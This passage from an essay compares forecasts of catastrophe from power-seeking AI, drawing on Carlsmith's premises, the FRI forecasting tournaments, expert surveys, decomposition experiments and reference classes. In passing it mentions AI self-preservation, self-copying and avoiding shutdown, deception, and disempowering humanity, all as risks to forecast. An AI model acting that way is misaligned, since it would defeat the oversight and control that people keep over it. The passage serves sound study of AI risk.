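Premise 1 requires APS systems to be feasible and affordable. Current AI systems beat the best humans at some mathematical and programming work, which is part of research and engineering. They also plan and complete long software projects. It is harder to check whether they are strategically aware. A model can write a competent essay on how an AI might gain power over people, but the essay doesn't show that the model uses that knowledge when it makes plans.

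Carlsmith's main doubt about premise 2 was that collections of specialized tools might do the valuable work just as well. Companies are instead competing to sell general-purpose agents, and their revenue has been growing several-fold a year.

Assuming both premises are true raises Carlsmith's estimate from 5.1% to 9.9%, the product of his other four figures. The table extends this calculation to the eight reviewers, with one more premise assumed true in each row.

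| Premises taken as true | Lowest of the eight | Carlsmith | Highest of the eight | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 5.1% | 44% | 108 |
| 1 | 1.4% | 7.9% | 57% | 42 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.7% | 9.9% | 63% | 37 |
| 1 to 3 | 6.3% | 25% | 84% | 13 |
| 1 to 4 | 10% | 38% | 93% | 9 |
| 1 to 5 | 50% | 95% | 98% | 2 |

If we assume the first two premises are true, the ratio between the reviewers' high and low estimates falls from 108 to 37. But the gap grows from 43 to 61 percentage points, because all the estimates rise and the high ones rise by more points. Whether the reviewers are closer to agreement therefore depends on whether we use the ratio or the gap.

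For a government that would restrict AI at a risk above 1%, the lowest estimate matters most. Garfinkel's and Aschenbrenner's products start below 1% but rise above it if the first two premises are true. All eight reviewers' estimates would then exceed the threshold, though they would still be far apart. Thorstad's estimate, however, would rise only to 0.00015%, less than 1/400,000 of Kokotajlo's, because he gives premise 3 a probability of 0.1% and premise 5 a probability of 0.5%.

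Finding that a premise is false would have a much larger effect. If safe systems proved about as easy to build as unsafe ones, every reviewer's product would drop to zero, and the reviewers would disagree only about routes to catastrophe that Carlsmith's argument leaves out.

Settling a premise also narrows one person's range. Suppose a forecaster gave premise 1 a probability of 40% to 90% and premise 2 one of 60% to 95%, and accepted Carlsmith's figures for the rest. The forecaster's estimate of catastrophe would range from 2.4% to 8.4%. Once both premises are known to be true, the estimate becomes a single figure, 9.9%, which is above the entire old range.

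The 9.9% comes from the figures Carlsmith gave for the later premises in 2021, so it is not a new forecast by him. Those figures were for any world in which the first two premises came true by 2070. If those two premises came true by 2026, people have had less time to work on alignment, and there are more years left in which something could go wrong. Evidence about how current systems behave should change the figures too.

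### Superforecasters and the tournament of 2022

The superforecasters gave Carlsmith's first three premises higher probabilities than he did, and the last three lower ones. Multiplying their medians for the first four premises gives a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does at least a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, compared with Carlsmith's 14%. Including the fifth premise reduces the superforecasters' figure to 0.5%, but Carlsmith's only to 5.4%. Multiplying medians gives only an approximation, but it is clear enough that the superforecasters and Carlsmith roughly agree about the disaster and differ tenfold about whether people would then permanently lose control.

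Carlsmith moved only slightly toward the superforecasters. He didn't find their written arguments very persuasive, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people give lower numbers than he does. He also wasn't sure how far to trust good forecasters on questions that look decades further ahead than the ones they had proved themselves on.

A larger comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. According to a summary by Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams and could win prizes for good explanations. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The tournament counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within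 five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the groups fell from about nine to six, while the gap grew from 1.8 percentage points to five. These comparisons are approximate because the two questions defined extinction slightly differently. The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers follow the same pattern when their first premises are assumed to be true.

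Despite their different estimates, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent various threats to humanity. Superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. They may have thought that work on reducing AI risk was short of funds.

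### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the two sides hadn't engaged deeply enough with each other's arguments, and FRI designed a follow-up partly to test this. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Participants debated online and on video calls, and the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project.

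They forecast existential catastrophe by 2100, defined narrowly as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or world output below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. A world in which AI rules over billions of people wouldn't count.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
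| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks, the highest estimate among the skeptics was still below the lowest among the concerned participants. Estimates had moved only slightly, and little of that movement came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

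Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the two sides disagree, because each could summarize the other's best arguments in nearly the same terms the other side used. One concerned participant summarized the skeptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive" and the concerned case as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". Soares's argument and the four survival stories differ on the same point, and recognizing this didn't resolve the disagreement.

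Both groups also thought very capable AI was likely. The median probability they gave to AI outperforming people in over 95% of economically important fields by 2100 was 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. For someone who thinks a catastrophe requires such AI, this sets an upper bound of about 90%, which excludes nobody's estimate. The groups disagreed about what would follow. The skeptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

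When the question covered a longer period and more outcomes, the groups nearly agreed. Skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. Much of the apparent disagreement about AI risk is therefore about timing and which outcomes count. Whether a few people would survive explains only part of the rest, because the median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity by 2100 was still 1% among skeptics and 32% in the concerned group.

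### Looking for a question that would settle it

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned group's median probability for this was 25%, and the skeptics' was 1%.

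| | If evaluators find these abilities | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics' median risk | 1% | 0.10% |
| Concerned group's median risk | 25% | 23% |

A positive finding would raise the skeptics' median tenfold, but they thought such a finding very unlikely. For a typical pair with one person from each side, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

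The laws of probability limit how likely any such question is to raise a low estimate substantially. A coherent forecaster's present estimate equals the average of the estimates they might hold after learning the answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance therefore can't see more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise that figure to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Skeptics may still learn something surprising that persuades them, but they can't expect this in advance. Rosenberg and colleagues also didn't ask what participants would believe if several surprising things happened together, and the combined effect might be much larger.

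Some popular topics mattered very little to the forecasts. Learning whether US economic growth would average more than 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 had no informational value for the median person on either side. Participants also expected progress in mathematics to change little. If AI solved new mathematical problems, the skeptics' median forecast would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the concerned group's would be 20% instead of 24%. This fits the calculation with Carlsmith's premises, where proof that AI is capable doesn't resolve most of the disagreement.

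One of the most informative questions for each side was whether people they respected would change their minds. Skeptics looked to other superforecasters, and the concerned group looked to leading alignment researchers. Relying partly on these people is reasonable if they would be responding to new evidence, but it also means that the estimates within each group aren't independent.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

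Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. One group saw AI as a tool that its users can control, and often agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. The other expected advanced AI to develop its own drives, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with the ideas behind the concern. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power and try to survive.

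Field suggests that safety researchers start by explaining such concepts more clearly. This may help people who have never encountered the arguments, but the skeptics in FRI's project studied them for weeks and hardly changed their minds. Concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers among them were recruited through a single fellowship.

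In a larger study of less severe disasters, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. They estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of risk would cause a catastrophe in the following five years if organizations and governments took no extra precautions. The average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24, and the highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. By the Fréchet bounds, the chance of a catastrophe from at least one of the 24 must then be at least 21.5%.

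These figures sound much more alarming than the superforecasters' 0.38%, but an event only had to cause a million deaths or $100 billion in losses to count as a catastrophe. The experts could have had either kind of harm in mind, and a $100 billion loss is far less severe than losing control of the future.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about both large and small disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters were more pessimistic about disasters of this size, with a median of 70%.

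The survey had separate questions about the probability of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
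| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A forecaster who accepts the figures for 2100, and thinks that progress between the two scenarios would bring an intermediate risk, must put the overall risk between 2% and 10%, whatever they believe about the pace of AI. This usefully narrows one person's estimate, but the pace explains little of the difference between people's estimates. It changes the median expert's estimate fivefold, while the eight reviewers' products differ by a factor of 108.

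### Experiments on breaking questions into parts

Psychologists have tested whether decomposition improves judgment, using questions with known answers. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) offered people a choice of bets. Most preferred a bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red to a bet with an even chance of winning, although the marble bet wins only 48% of the time. They also preferred the even bet to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, although the marble bet wins 52% of the time. So people tend to overestimate the probability of long conjunctions and underestimate that of long disjunctions. This supports Carlsmith's view that direct guesses are also biased, and that working through the steps can correct the bias.

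But the people in that experiment knew the probability of each draw. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people to estimate unfamiliar quantities, either directly or by estimating several factors and multiplying them. Multiplying improved accuracy when the answer was an extreme number that people were very unsure about. For other questions, it often made the estimates worse. People are unsure about the risk from AI, but decomposition works best when they know the parts better than the whole. Few people can judge premise 3 much more easily than catastrophe itself.

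The choice of parts also affects people's estimates. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each was the cause. When the diagram named six causes, people assigned 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw the same diagram without three of those causes, which had received 39% in total. The second group should therefore have assigned 47% to "all other problems", but it assigned only 14%. Experienced mechanics also largely overlooked the missing causes.

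A forecaster who works from someone else's list of routes or survival stories is therefore likely to assign too little probability to the "other" branch. Two people with equal knowledge could disagree only because they started from different lists.

Splitting a category can also inflate its estimated probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked students to estimate the probability that a random death in the United States had various causes. They gave natural causes 58%, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when the question listed accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately. Together, the detailed estimates added up to 126%. A forecaster who lists many routes to catastrophe and many ways to survive could inflate both probabilities and end up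 with a lower bound above the upper one.

These experiments suggest that decomposition can correct some errors while introducing others, and that forecasters should try more than one way of dividing the question. None of the experiments tested bounds on AI risk.

### What reference classes give instead

Counting past cases also leaves a wide range. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects reference classes that superhuman AI might loosely fit. Depending on how he interpreted and combined them, the probability that it causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a difference of more than 1,600 times.

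The table gives his weighted averages for some of the classes, over fifty years.

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Species that died out because a much more intelligent one appeared | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Human extinction from other suggested threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Human extinction from a threatening invention | 3.9% | 2.8% |
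| Products with serious defects, such as cars and drugs | 2.3% | 0.06% |

The arithmetic mean differs by a factor of more than a thousand between the first two classes. The figure for extinct species also changes by a factor of about 13 depending on the kind of average.

The estimate for the class of inventions depends heavily on judgment about what to count, because there is no official list of inventions that once looked threatening. No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed frequency is zero. Freitas-Groff instead uses a standard statistical formula that, after n cases without extinction, gives the next case a 0.5/(n + 1) probability of causing it. Counting seven threatening inventions in history gives 6.3%, and counting 81 gives 0.6%. His own estimates for this class cover almost exactly that range.

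He calls the work rough and invites readers to adjust the results. He also defends it against the complaint that each side will pick the class that suits it. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which one a person has to rely on to reach a high or low number. In his results, the more weight people give to what humans did to other animals, the more they should worry.

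FRI's project found the same division. Concerned participants started from the fact that a more intelligent species has often driven others to extinction, while skeptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. Reasoning about structure did not remove either side's need to choose a reference class, and that choice probably influenced the probabilities they gave to the individual steps.

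Freitas-Groff's figures do support one conclusion of the physical arguments, that disempowerment is easier to bring about than extinction. His estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would control range from 5% to 60%, well above most of his estimates of the probability of extinction. But the share of resources that AI controls is not the probability that it disempowers people. Governments already control a large share, and AI could manage half of the world's wealth on people's behalf without disempowering anyone.

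### Whether anyone's estimates are accurate

Nobody can yet score a forecast of catastrophe by 2100, so the evidence on accuracy comes from easier questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 of 172 questions from the 2022 tournament that had known answers.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability, and experts 8.6%. Across four tests of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumes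 nothing will change.

The correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 was close to zero.

This bears on an exchange between two commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the eight-week project. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical evidence is against them. The other accepted this but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, so an argument that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is probably not good enough to be an exception. The tournament weakens this appeal to track records, at least for AI, since the superforecasters did worse than the experts on that subject, but it doesn't show that the experts' estimates of extinction are right either.

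We can run a smaller test on the estimates of Carlsmith's reviewers. If premise 1 is now true, Wallace's 10%, Aschenbrenner's 25% and Garfinkel's 30% look too low, and all three also gave low estimates of the overall risk. But the anonymous computer scientist did best on premise 1, with over 99%, and put the overall risk at under 0.001%. Thorstad and Kokotajlo gave premise 1 almost the same probability, 75% and 77%, but Thorstad's overall estimate was the lowest of all and Kokotajlo's was among the highest. We therefore can't infer much about who is right on premises 3 and 5 from who was right about how capable AI would become.
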